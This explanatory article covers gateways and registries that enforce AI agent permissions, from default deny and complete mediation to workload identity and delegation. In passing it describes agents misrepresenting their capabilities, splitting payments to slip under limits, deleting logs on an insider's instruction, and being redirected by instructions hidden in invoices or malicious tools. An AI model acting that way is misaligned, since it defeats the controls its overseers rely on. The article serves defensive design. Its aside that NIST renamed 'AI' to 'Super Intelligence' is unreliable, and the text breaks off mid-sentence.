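# Governance gateways for AI agents: enforcing registry declarations at runtime and keeping unregistered agents out of production

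## What an agent registry and a gateway are

An agent registry is an organisation's authoritative list of the AI agents it has approved and what each may do. A gateway is a checkpoint between agents and the organisation's live systems that can allow, refuse or hold each request it receives. Organisations that run both want to limit each registered agent to what its entry permits. They also want to stop unregistered agents from doing anything, which is harder.

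An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as a database query, a payment or an email. A language model alone produces only text, so the harm a bad choice can do depends on the tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written jointly by six national cyber agencies, also lists external data sources, memory and planning workflows as usual parts of an agent. The agencies add that some agents create sub-agents. This makes it harder to keep a list of agents.

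Production means the live systems and data an organisation runs on, as opposed to test copies. Agents increasingly reach tools there through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. Discovery matters for governance because an agent can find a tool that nobody considered when approving the agent. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that MCP relies on two older standards, OAuth and OpenID Connect, to delegate rights and confirm identity.

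An online retailer might have an agent that handles refunds. Its registry would hold one record for that agent, which names the team responsible for it and the two tools the agent may use, one to look up orders and one to issue refunds up to a set amount.

### Why a list by itself blocks nothing

Suppose the retailer has the registry but no gateway. The refund agent calls the payment system with an API key, a secret string that works like a password between programs. The payment system checks the key and pays out, but nothing checks the registry. A month later, someone in marketing builds a second agent, copies the same key from a configuration file and connects the agent to the same payment system without registering it. Because the key is valid, the payment system accepts this agent's requests too.

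Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST's cybersecurity centre explain in a 2026 post, *Back to the Future*, that static keys of this kind do not prove identity, so any person or service that obtains one can use it. They add that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A worse variant occurs when people hand their own personal and work credentials to agents, which Fisher and Galluzzo describe as a common pattern. To the system behind the login page, an agent with an employee's password looks like the employee, so the logs will record the agent's actions as the employee's. Even a perfect registry would not help the retailer, because nothing about the request marks it as an agent's.

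*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes protection as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard needs some way of knowing who may enter, and each visitor needs a reliable way to identify himself. In the retailer's case, the gateway is the guard, the registry supplies the information about who may enter, and the agent identifies itself with its credential. The wall is whatever stops an agent from reaching production some other way, and the gateway can't control access without it.

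### Deciding and enforcing

Refusing a request at a gateway involves two jobs that engineers usually keep apart. One component, usually called the policy decision point, decides whether the request is acceptable. Another, the policy enforcement point, sits in the request's path and acts on that decision. The standard reference for both is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), also known as NIST SP 800-207. Zero trust is the principle that a request should not be trusted merely because it comes from inside the company's network or from a machine the company owns.

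CyberDefenders' *What Is Zero Trust Architecture?* describes the sequence for a person on a laptop, and it applies to agents with little change. The refund agent calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The enforcement point stops the call before it reaches the payment system and sends the decision point the agent's identity, the tool and the amount. The decision point looks up the agent's record, evaluates the policies (machine-readable rules) that apply and returns an answer. The enforcement point then forwards the call or sends back a refusal. The agent never connects directly to the payment system.

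The decision can draw on more than the registry record. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), written with human users in mind, lists as factors the requester's identity and role, the device's health, the resource's sensitivity, the user's location and whether the behaviour is consistent.

One reason for the split is that a company has many entry points and wants one set of rules for all of them, so that when someone suspends an agent's record, every entry point blocks that agent from then on. The split also makes it easier to see how an arrangement can look complete and still fail. A company can have a registry, well-written policies and a decision point that always returns the right answer, yet block nothing on a path that has no enforcement point. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* similarly separates, for operating systems, the specification of who may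 do what from the mechanism that enforces it.

### Default deny and complete mediation

The enforcing mechanism in that chapter is a reference monitor. Computer scientists generally credit the idea to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel worried that a malicious user would subvert the operating system from inside by writing programs for it. A reference monitor is a single mechanism that must meet three conditions: every access must go through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to check that it works. It is reasonable to ask anyone selling a gateway whether it meets these conditions too.

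Saltzer and Schroeder credit the panel's chairman, E. L. Glaser, with suggesting in 1965 the principle now usually called default deny, under which the system refuses anything the rules do not expressly permit. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer leaves something off the list of what is permitted, a legitimate user is refused and complains, and somebody fixes the list. An omission from a list of what is forbidden allows access instead, and may go unnoticed in normal use.

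The case for denying by default is even stronger for agents, because a list of forbidden agents could not include one that an employee started this morning. The drawback is that every useful new agent is blocked until someone registers it. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, addresses this kind of drawback by requiring protection to be easy enough that people apply it routinely and correctly.

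(They named the default-deny principle "fail-safe defaults", which invites confusion with a separate question: whether a gateway should refuse or allow requests when the gateway itself has broken down. A gateway can deny by default on a normal day and still let everything through during an outage.)

Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "complete mediation" for the rule that the system must check every access to every object, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They drew two consequences that apply directly to agents. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

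The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the second point with a hypothetical customer-support agent. An organisation grants the agent and a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up, and an attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on cached authorisation decisions, the attacker can reach sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this flaw half a century earlier.

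Smith (2012) found in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege (giving each program only the access its job needs) had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Anderson had already suggested a reason, which is that a system designed without security has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit.

An agent gateway is usually a retrofit. It goes in front of databases and payment systems that are older than the agents and can still be reached without going through it. Anderson's objection therefore applies most strongly to the first of the three conditions, that the monitor run on every access. It applies less to tampering, because a gateway can run on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter.

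### Two rules about what is unregistered

People use the phrase "block anything unregistered" for two different rules. The first bars unregistered agents from making calls. The second bars all agents, registered or not, from calling a tool or service that is missing from the approved list.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, in the identity management part of their guidance, keeping a trusted registry of agents and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in it. In the part on third-party components, they recommend keeping a trusted registry of those components and restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions.

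At the retailer, the two rules block different calls. The marketing team's agent breaks the caller rule but not the destination rule, because the payment system is on the approved list. Now suppose the refund agent, which is properly registered, discovers an outside currency-conversion tool through MCP and tries to send it customer details. The call satisfies the caller rule, so only the destination rule stops it.

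The agencies warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones, that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model that called it.

The rules also require checkpoints in different places. The checkpoint has to be in front of production, where every caller must arrive, to keep out unregistered callers, and on the agents' outbound path to keep them from reaching unapproved destinations. An outbound checkpoint handles only the traffic routed through it. Nobody sets up that routing for an agent they don't know about, so the checkpoint misses the agent unless the network blocks every other route out. A product that is good at blocking unapproved tools may therefore do nothing about unregistered agents, so buyers need to ask which rule it applies.

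Both rules together still leave a gap. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a software-update agent broad write access to its files. A malicious insider tells the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the agent and the systems it writes to were all on the approved lists, neither rule would have stopped the agent from deleting the logs. A narrower permission would have, as would a rule that took into account who gave the instruction. Registration determines which agents may connect and which systems they may connect to, but the organisation still has to specify what each agent may do there.

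### Why now, and what official guidance asks for

Organisations took up registries and gateways in 2025 and 2026 because agents had begun to act on live systems faster than anyone was tracking them. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, describes agents as increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments, and TechInformed, a trade publication, reports faster adoption alongside gaps in what companies can see. Fisher and Galluzzo blame pressure to show a return on AI spending, which has led companies to put features before security. A NIST post says most of the resulting problems are decades old, but agents add speed, scale and a tendency to try several routes to a goal. It also says many vendors are now building agent registries. These accounts are informed descriptions, not measurements, though they agree on the direction.

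The most direct official statement is guidance from six agencies: the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April, but the New Zealand agency's page for the document, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), gives 1 May. The guidance has no legal force.

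Besides the two rules, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, with keys or certificates that the registry ties to authorised roles. They want a central policy decision point to verify identity and authorisation for each request while the agent is running, which amounts to complete mediation. They also recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are live, since the list will become inaccurate over time. For now, they would limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

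The agencies address their advice on registries mainly to developers of agents, and invite vendors and operators to consult it when choosing what to buy. This is odd because the operator owns the production environment and would have to refuse unregistered agents. The agencies support their recommendations with scenarios and offer no figures on how well a registry with enforcement works.

In a concept paper that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published in February 2026, Booth and colleagues propose a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper consists largely of questions, such as what information is essential to an agent's identity, whether that identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how to set minimum privileges for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. They plan to apply the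 zero-trust guidelines of SP 800-207 and to limit the first effort to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. External agents from untrusted sources are out of scope.

Comments closed on 2 April, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. NIST's current project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, instead of "AI"), offers a summary of those comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The concept paper promised a practice guide with worked implementations as the end product, but the page does not yet list one. Organisations that follow the six agencies' advice are therefore turning away unregistered agents while NIST is still gathering views on what should identify an agent.

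## What a registry record declares and which parts can be enforced

A registry record usually includes who is responsible for the agent, what the agent is for and what it may access. A gateway can enforce only some of these entries. It can block a call to a tool that is missing from the record, but it has no comparable way to block a call that serves the wrong purpose.

Suppose the retailer adds an agent that pays supplier invoices. The agent may read invoices and make payments of up to 500 euros in production, and a person must approve anything larger. Its record might have eleven fields, most of which translate into a rule for the gateway:

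| Field | Entry | Rule for the gateway | When a check is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | invoice-payer | Refuse a caller that cannot prove it is invoice-payer | On each request |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | None | At registration |
| Purpose | Pay supplier invoices that are due | None | Not mechanically |
| Version | 3.2 | Refuse any other version | On each request |
| Tools | read_invoice, make_payment | Refuse any other tool | On each request |
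| Data classes | Supplier invoices, supplier bank details | Refuse access to data with any other label | On each request for access; with knowledge of earlier steps for where the data goes next |
| Environments | Production | Refuse calls to any other environment | On each request |
| Network destinations | Invoice archive, the bank's payment service | Refuse any other address | On each request |
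| Actions needing approval | Payments above 500 euros | Hold the payment until there is proof of approval | With knowledge of earlier steps |
| Lifecycle state | Active | Refuse unless the state is active | On each request |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 | Refuse after this date | On each request |

### Checks at registration

Software can reject a registration form that names no owner, and it can look up a named owner in the staff directory. A reviewer can ask the named owner, such as the head of accounts payable, whether they know about the agent. These checks don't help the gateway decide whether to allow a particular payment, and the owner field goes out of date when the owner leaves. If the registry checks owners only once, it will slowly fill with agents that have no current owner. One remedy is to link the registry to the staff directory so that an owner's departure suspends the agent's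 record. The gateway can then act on the suspension, because it already checks the lifecycle state.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released a preview of an agent registry in April 2026. Administrators can approve records before other people in the organisation can discover them, according to AWS (2026), and each organisation sets its own criteria for security, compliance and how much detail a record needs. The registry also validates each agent's record against the schema of the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for communication between agents, according to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*. This check can confirm that a record has the right fields in the right form, but not that the description is accurate, so a record that described invoice-payer as an agent that only reads invoices would pass.

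### Checks on each request

A gateway can enforce seven of the eleven fields by comparing a single request with the record. Two of the seven, the identifier and the version, also require proof from outside the record. The agent has to prove its identity, and evidence such as a definition hash has to link the running program to version 3.2. A definition hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the agent's code, prompt or tool configuration changes.

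The tool list is easy to enforce, but it restricts an agent less than it may appear to. An agent allowed to call make_payment could pay 5 euros or 5 million, so the gateway can enforce the 500-euro limit only if it can read the amount in the call. If the tool accepts only an invoice number and looks up the amount itself, the payment system would have to apply the limit instead. The gateway also needs to check the currency, because a rule that compares only the numbers would allow a payment of 500 pounds. Whether a limit in the record can be enforced therefore depends partly on the people who design the tools, who may never have seen the record.

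Data classes are harder to enforce because a request for document 4417 doesn't show what the document contains. The gateway can enforce this field only if someone has labelled the data, and it will enforce a label even when it is wrong. For example, an invoice from the company's health insurer might list employees and their treatments but be labelled in the archive as a supplier invoice.

Registries use the lifecycle state for different purposes. AWS's *RegistryRecordSummary* reference page lists the states draft, pending approval, approved, rejected and deprecated, and explains them mainly by whether other people can discover the record. A gateway needs a state that determines whether it accepts the agent's calls. This is separate from discovery, since a company might want to stop other teams from adopting an old agent while letting it finish its existing work.

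InfoQ (2026), a software trade publication, reports that a tester found updating any record in the AWS registry returns it to draft and requires fresh approval. That is a reasonable precaution in a directory. But if a gateway refused every agent whose record was in draft, correcting a spelling mistake in the invoice-payer agent's description would halt supplier payments until someone approved the correction. A registry that feeds a gateway would do better to keep the last approved version in force while the new one waits for review.

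### Checks that need a history

When invoice-payer tries to pay 900 euros, the gateway can tell from the request that the amount is over the limit, but not whether anyone approved it. A note from the agent saying its manager agreed is weak evidence, since the agent could have misread an email or made the approval up. The gateway needs proof from the system in which the manager gave the approval. That proof must name the invoice, the amount and the payee, and be valid only once. Otherwise the agent could use an approval to pay one supplier 900 euros to pay another supplier the same amount.

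The agent could also split a 900-euro bill into two payments of 450 euros, each under the 500-euro limit. This could happen without malice, because a refusal at 900 euros is an obvious reason to try a smaller amount. To catch it, the gateway has to keep a running total for each invoice or supplier. The record would also have to state the limit as a total for each invoice or supplier, instead of "payments above 500 euros".

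Some risks come from the order of permitted actions. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026), an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The task permits both actions and both tools are harmless, but the sequence could carry private records out of the company. ToolGuardian, a system that sits between an agent and its tools, blocks the sequence because an external update follows a sensitive read and no exception covers the transfer. Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single tool call and 8 with several steps.

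The researchers wrote three versions of the system, which applied the same policy using formal logic rules, ordinary hand-written code and a language model. All three classified every scenario correctly, but the researchers acknowledge that they designed the scenarios and rules together, so this is weak evidence of how the versions would do elsewhere. In a more informative follow-up test, they removed the rules about combinations from the hand-written version. It still got all 12 single calls right but wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 multi-step cases. A gateway that compares each call with the record without tracking earlier calls would have the same weakness.

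The invoice-payer agent has only two tools, so few such combinations are possible. An agent with twenty tools has 380 ordered pairs of different tools, and nobody filling in a registration form will think through all of them.

### Why purpose resists a rule

A fraudster emails the retailer an invoice for 480 euros from a supplier that doesn't exist. The agent reads it and pays. The identity, version, tool, environment, destination and amount all match the record, but the payment is outside the stated purpose because the retailer never owed the money.

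People state an agent's purpose in business terms, but a gateway handles tool names, addresses and numbers. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a design proposal without experimental data, gives the example of the instruction "investigate the failed deployment", which may become file reads, new processes, network connections, use of credentials and configuration changes on the machine. Each of these operations could be part of an honest investigation or a theft.

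An organisation can turn part of a purpose into rules. The retailer could stop the fake invoice by requiring that the payee is on its list of known suppliers, that the invoice matches a purchase order and that nobody has already paid it. To stop a real supplier from billing for goods that never arrived, the retailer would also need to check deliveries. These conditions replace the purpose, but they cover only the frauds that somebody thought of.

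An alternative is to show each request to a language model and ask whether it fits the purpose. In a related test by Ravindran and Deochake, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 20 out of 20 to 15 when they removed the explicit rules from its instructions but kept the same facts about each tool. It made four wrong refusals and gave one wrong permission. A more capable model might do better, but four wrong refusals in 20 would leave many suppliers unpaid. A fraudster can also write an invoice to mislead both the model that judges the request and the one that pays it.

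The purpose field is still worth filling in because a reviewer can compare the rest of the record with it. If the stated purpose is to pay invoices but the tool list includes one that edits payroll, the reviewer can spot the mismatch in seconds.

### What published formats contain

Published formats differ in which of these fields they include, mostly because their designers had different uses in mind.

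*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry design that lets people and programs find and reuse agents. Each agent has a manifest, a machine-readable declaration of its identifier, capabilities, supported protocols, permissions, dependencies and lifecycle state. The manifest also includes an evidence policy, which states what kind of test results should support the agent's claims. The registry validates the manifest at publication and stores it under a hash, so anyone who retrieves it later can detect a change.

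The permissions cover network access, files, tools and data handling, which is much of the information a gateway would need. However, AgentHub's designers deliberately left out any part that runs agents. If someone marks a version as revoked, AgentHub stops offering it in lookups, but a copy that is already running keeps running unless another system checks the registry and stops it.

Their example manifest, for an agent that reviews code, also mixes enforceable and unenforceable terms in a single list of plain-English constraints, and the format doesn't distinguish between them. A code-hosting service could enforce the constraint that bars direct writes to the main branch, the official copy of the code. Another constraint requires the agent to cite evidence for security claims when available, and somebody would have to read the review to check that it did.

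*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, includes a format closer to what a gateway needs. Its sample "capability manifest" describes a set of file tools rather than an agent. It confines reading and writing to one workspace folder, lasts 3,600 seconds, covers at most 100 calls and requires a user's approval for anything beyond that. The publisher's signature proves who made the declaration and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the declaration is true.

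A companion policy translates the declaration into rules. It checks that the file path is inside the workspace and that the grant is still valid. For a write involving a file larger than 10 megabytes, it requires the user's approval and blocks the write if no answer comes within 30 seconds. The limits on time and number of calls also suit payments, but they need to be set carefully. The same grant would let invoice-payer make 100 payments of 500 euros in an hour, a total of 50,000 euros, without anyone's approval.

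Chen and colleagues present the manifest and the policy as illustrations and warn against deploying them unchanged. They also checked ten benchmarks for agent security and found that none included permission manifests, so none measured whether agents used tools beyond a declared scope. The case for enforcing such declarations therefore rests mostly on older security practice rather than on measurements of agents.

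*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes agent-permissions.json, a file that a website's owner publishes for visiting agents. It resembles robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell search engines which pages not to crawl. The website's owner writes this declaration, whereas a registry declaration usually comes from the team that built the agent.

The format separates two kinds of instruction. Resource rules apply to particular elements of a page, and software can check them exactly. For example, a rule can forbid an agent from clicking a button, limit it to ten clicks an hour, or require it to ask a person first. Action guidelines are written in ordinary language, such as "do not send direct messages to users", and the agent's developer passes them to the language model. Marro and colleagues accept that this can't guarantee compliance and warn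 that a hostile site could use the guidelines to manipulate the agent.

The standard deliberately leaves out enforcement because small sites could not afford to run it, a standard limited to permissions is easier to keep stable, and enforcement methods will change. A developer can still build the resource rules into an agent's browser software so that it blocks forbidden clicks, and the group behind the standard published a library to help with this. But the site then relies on the agent's developer to apply the rules. The record of robots.txt suggests that this works for some visitors but not all, since the big search engines mostly obey it while scrapers that want as much data as possible often don't.

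A company can put a gateway in front of its own payment system, so it doesn't need to depend on goodwill. It could still usefully copy the separation by keeping the rules a gateway enforces in one part of invoice-payer's record and the statements for human readers in another. This would help keep readers from mistaking the purpose field for a control.

Commercial records can contain less than any of these. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for agents lists an identifier, location, description, version, protocols, skills and a few other fields. It has no top-level fields for owner, permissions or expiry date, though a customer might add them in a general attributes field. AWS also lets customers define their own schema for resources that don't fit its standard types. Both standard records mainly describe an agent's capabilities, which helps colleagues looking for an agent, but someone has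 to record the permissions a gateway needs separately.

### Records that are wrong from the start

A gateway that enforces a record in full also enforces its mistakes. The most likely mistake is probably granting too much authority. One supplier sends an invoice for 5,000 euros each December, so the team that registers invoice-payer asks for a limit of 5,000 euros to avoid the annual interruption. For the rest of the year, anyone who deceives the agent can take ten times as much per payment. Chen and colleagues describe the general problem as an agent inheriting more authority from its user or account than any single task requires.

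An agent can also get excessive permissions when someone copies another agent's record. If someone registers invoice-payer by duplicating the refund agent's record and changing only the name, owner and purpose, the refund tool stays on the list. The new record is complete and correctly formatted, and its owner is real, so the gateway will let invoice-payer issue refunds. Pautsch and colleagues plan to measure how often manifests with excessive permissions pass validation, but their paper has no results yet.

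A record can also be false, and questioning the agent may not reveal this. Pautsch and colleagues set up eight agents with overlapping skills and ran 24 search queries, each with one best answer. A text search of the agents' written descriptions ranked the right agent first 83% of the time. When the system then interviewed the leading candidates about their abilities, that figure fell to 74%, though the right agent appeared in the top three slightly more often. Interviewing also raised the average query time from about half a second to 101 seconds. The researchers noticed agents misrepresenting their capabilities during the test, but they don't say how much of the drop this explains.

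Watching what software does is more promising. Ravindran and Deochake tested this on 16 tools of the kind agents reach through MCP. Eight were harmless, and eight were malicious variants of real open-source tools that kept the original descriptions and functions. One malicious tool converts PDF files to text, as advertised, but also sends the contents to an outside address.

ToolGuardian collects evidence about each tool in four stages. It reads the description, records the tool's requests to the operating system, runs the tool with sample inputs and simulated external services, and analyses the source code. It then compares the description with the observed effects and notes mismatches, such as network access that the description doesn't mention. A policy uses these findings to reject the tool or to admit it with restrictions, with a warning or freely.

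With descriptions alone, the version based on logic rules judged 8 of the 16 tools correctly, no better than chance. It rejected five of the malicious tools and five of the harmless ones, which is unsurprising because the malicious tools had kept the descriptions of honest ones. Adding the operating-system requests raised the number correct to 13, and adding the observed effects raised it to 14, or 88%. With the same evidence, the hand-written code and the language model also scored 14, so the improvement came mainly from better evidence rather than the method of deciding.

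The 88% somewhat overstates the system's performance because it counts a harmless tool as correctly handled even if ToolGuardian admitted it with restrictions, and all eight harmless tools got restrictions. The policy rejected six of the eight malicious tools and admitted the other two with a restriction or a warning. No tool got in without one or the other, and a team waiting to use a harmless tool would have noticed the restrictions. With only 16 tools, each one changes the score by about six percentage points.

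When the system also read the source code, it caught a seventh malicious tool but rejected two harmless ones, and its score fell back to 13. One was a terminal controller, a tool for running commands on a computer, whose legitimate functions look dangerous in code. However, a trial run without the source code reveals only the behaviour that its inputs trigger. A tool that steals data only from invoices above 10,000 euros would pass a test that used smaller ones. Closed-source tools offer no code to read, so a trial run may be the best evidence available for them.

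## How the gateway establishes which agent is calling

A gateway can apply invoice-payer's record only if it knows that a request comes from invoice-payer. Another program that can impersonate the agent gains every permission in that record.

An API key is poor proof of which agent is calling because it is a bearer credential, meaning that any program with a copy can use it, as the marketing team's agent did. The agent also sends the key with every request, so the key can leak from the receiving system as well as from the agent's own files.

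An agent's name in a request doesn't prove which agent is calling. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) warn in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that if a gateway reads the caller's name from a request header, the agent in effect chooses its own identity. The paper describes a control system that their company is piloting with a few customers.

A better method uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The program signs data with a private key that it never sends to anyone. Other systems use the matching public key to check the signature, but they can't use it to produce one. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. With a private key and a certificate, invoice-payer can prove its name without revealing anything that a thief could reuse. Whoever gives the agent its key and certificate still has to know which program is receiving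 them.

### From a running program to a record

A workload identity is a credential for a running program rather than a person. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such identities. Each SPIFFE identifier combines a trust domain with a path. The retailer might use the path finance/invoice-payer in the trust domain for its production systems. All certificates in a trust domain trace back to the same root keys. SPIFFE's guidance is to use separate trust domains for test and production, so a production gateway can reject a test agent by not trusting the test domain's keys.

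SPIRE is software that implements the standard, with a central server and a helper program on each machine. (The SPIRE documentation calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.) Following the steps in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, invoice-payer would reach its record like this:

1. An administrator enters invoice-payer's identifier on the server, with the conditions a program must meet to receive it, such as the account it runs under and its location on disk.
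2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it presents an identity document from Amazon, and the server asks Amazon to confirm it.
3. The server sends the helper the entries that apply to that machine and signs certificates for them.
4. Invoice-payer starts up and asks the helper for its identity, without presenting a password or key.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and compares that process's properties with the conditions. If they match, it hands over a private key and a certificate.
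6. Invoice-payer connects to the gateway and proves that it holds the private key.
7. The gateway checks the certificate against the trust domain's root keys, reads the identifier and looks up the record with that identifier.

In this sequence, the platform identifies the program by where and how it runs, so developers never handle a secret that they could paste into a configuration file.

The server's list in step 1 is separate from the agent registry, and different people usually maintain them. Infrastructure engineers decide which programs get certificates, and a governance team decides which agents may act. The lookup in step 7 works only if both lists use the same identifier. Some products look up something other than a record, such as an access policy. In Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway uses the agent's SPIFFE identifier to find a policy that covers the destination,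 and refuses the request if there is none.

SPIFFE also assumes that programs on a machine are isolated well enough that a malicious one can't steal another's credentials, and leaves that isolation to whoever runs the machine. The assumption matters more for agents that can write and run their own code. If two agents share a container and an account, and the conditions mention nothing more specific, the helper can't tell them apart and either can collect the other's certificate.

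These certificates expire quickly. Oswal and Cadeddu's last for minutes, while those described in Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* last 24 hours and renew automatically. A short life limits how long a stolen key is useful, but waiting for a certificate to expire is a slow way to stop an agent. If the retailer suspends invoice-payer at 9:00 a.m., a 24-hour certificate issued at 8:55 stays valid until 8:55 the next day. The gateway therefore also has to check the record's lifecycle state on every request. Oswal and Cadeddu do this with a kill switch that their system checks before each action.

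All of this takes more work than using an API key. Oswal and Cadeddu's system needs an extra container beside every agent to obtain and renew credentials, which they call the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. A developer can paste in an API key in a minute, which is probably a large part of why so many agents still use one.

### Mutual TLS and DPoP

Step 6 can work in two ways. One is mutual Transport Layer Security (TLS), a form of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In ordinary TLS, when a customer connects to a bank's website, the bank's server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, while the customer's browser normally does neither. In mutual TLS, both sides do this. Invoice-payer produces a new signature for each connection, so an attacker can't record an old signature and reuse it.

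Many systems also ask for an access token, a temporary credential that an authorisation server issues under the OAuth standard. An ordinary token is a bearer credential, so anyone who obtains it can use it, as with an API key. In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, Campbell, Bradley and colleagues specify how to tie a token to its holder's certificate, so that it is useless without the private key. Google applies this to agents, whose tokens work only from the environment where the agent is supposed to run, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*.

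Mutual TLS proves who is at the other end of a single connection. If a load balancer or gateway sits in the middle, the agent's connection ends there, and the system behind it receives a new connection from the intermediary. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by putting the proof inside the request. The agent sends a signed proof when it asks for a token, and the authorisation server ties the token to the agent's public key. The agent then attaches a new proof to every request. The proof covers the type of request, the destination address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The receiving server checks the signature, checks that the key is the one tied to the token, and refuses a proof that is too old or was made for a different address.

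Someone who finds the token in a log can't produce these proofs. An attacker who captures both a token and its proof could only repeat the same type of request to the same address for a short time, and the server can prevent this by recording each proof's unique number. Google uses both methods: mutual TLS between the agent and the gateway, and DPoP beyond the gateway.

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the content of the request. If an attacker controlled an intermediary and changed a payment from 480 to 4,800 euros, the proof would still pass. Fett and colleagues rely on TLS to protect the content, but TLS protects it only within each connection. The standard allows implementers to add more of the request to the proof, which seems worth doing for payments. A DPoP proof shows that the sender holds a certain key, but the authorisation server has to establish separately that the key belongs to invoice-payer.

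Neither method helps if the attacker is already inside the application. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code running there can use the key without stealing it. An agent that pays invoices is open to a simpler version of this attack, because instructions hidden in an invoice can redirect it without any malicious code. The resulting requests pass every identity check because they come from the real agent and use its real key.

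Standards for putting these pieces together are still in draft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating agents as another kind of workload and applying existing standards to them. An earlier version called static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity", according to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a vendor's summary. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with one under the group's own name. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from inside that effort, argues that the necessary standards already exist but people have not assembled them. That looks right for one agent calling one gateway, but it is less convincing when the agent is working for somebody else.

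### When an agent acts for a person

Suppose an accounts clerk asks invoice-payer to pay a supplier. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes two ways to pass on the clerk's authority. With impersonation, the agent gets a token that makes it look like the clerk. With delegation, the token identifies the clerk as the person whose authority is being used, and its "act" field identifies invoice-payer as the party using it.

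The gateway needs to identify both the user and the agent because each has its own limits. A clerk may be allowed to read payroll files, but the registry record for the agent invoice-payer doesn't include them, so the gateway should refuse the agent's request for one. Conversely, a warehouse worker has no authority to make payments, but invoice-payer does. If the gateway checks only the agent, the worker can get a payment made by asking invoice-payer for it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to act for them.

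The cautious rule of allowing only what both the person and the agent may do doesn't fit every agent. The retailer's customers have no access to the payment system, yet the refund agent's purpose is to issue refunds at their request. For this agent, the gateway should use the customer's identity to decide which orders the agent may act on, and the agent's record to decide whether it may issue a refund.

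When an agent acts on a user's behalf, Google's audit logs show both the agent's identity and the user's. If customers use Google's agent identities with its gateway and Gemini Enterprise, its workplace AI product, the user's credentials also stay encrypted until they reach the gateway. The agent never holds them in usable form, which is much better than employees giving agents their passwords.

But there is no agreed way to record who is acting for whom. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's proposal to the IETF, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications include the "act" field but don't define a consistent way to use it across token formats, or to mark what kind of entity the actor is. A company that buys agents from several vendors may therefore receive tokens in several layouts. If its gateway doesn't read the actor in one of them, the request will appear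 to come from the clerk alone.

### When an agent delegates to another agent

Invoice-payer might pass scanned invoices to a second agent, document-reader, which extracts the amounts. Authority then passes from the clerk to invoice-payer to document-reader. OAuth tokens can record this chain by nesting one "act" field inside another. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that recording the chain does not reduce the authority passed along it.

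Muruaga proposes that software outside the language model calculate a narrower scope at each step. A scope consists of permitted resources (R), permitted types of action (A), permitted classes of data (D) and prohibited combinations of actions (X). When an agent with scope 1 delegates to an agent whose own role has scope 2, the second agent works with

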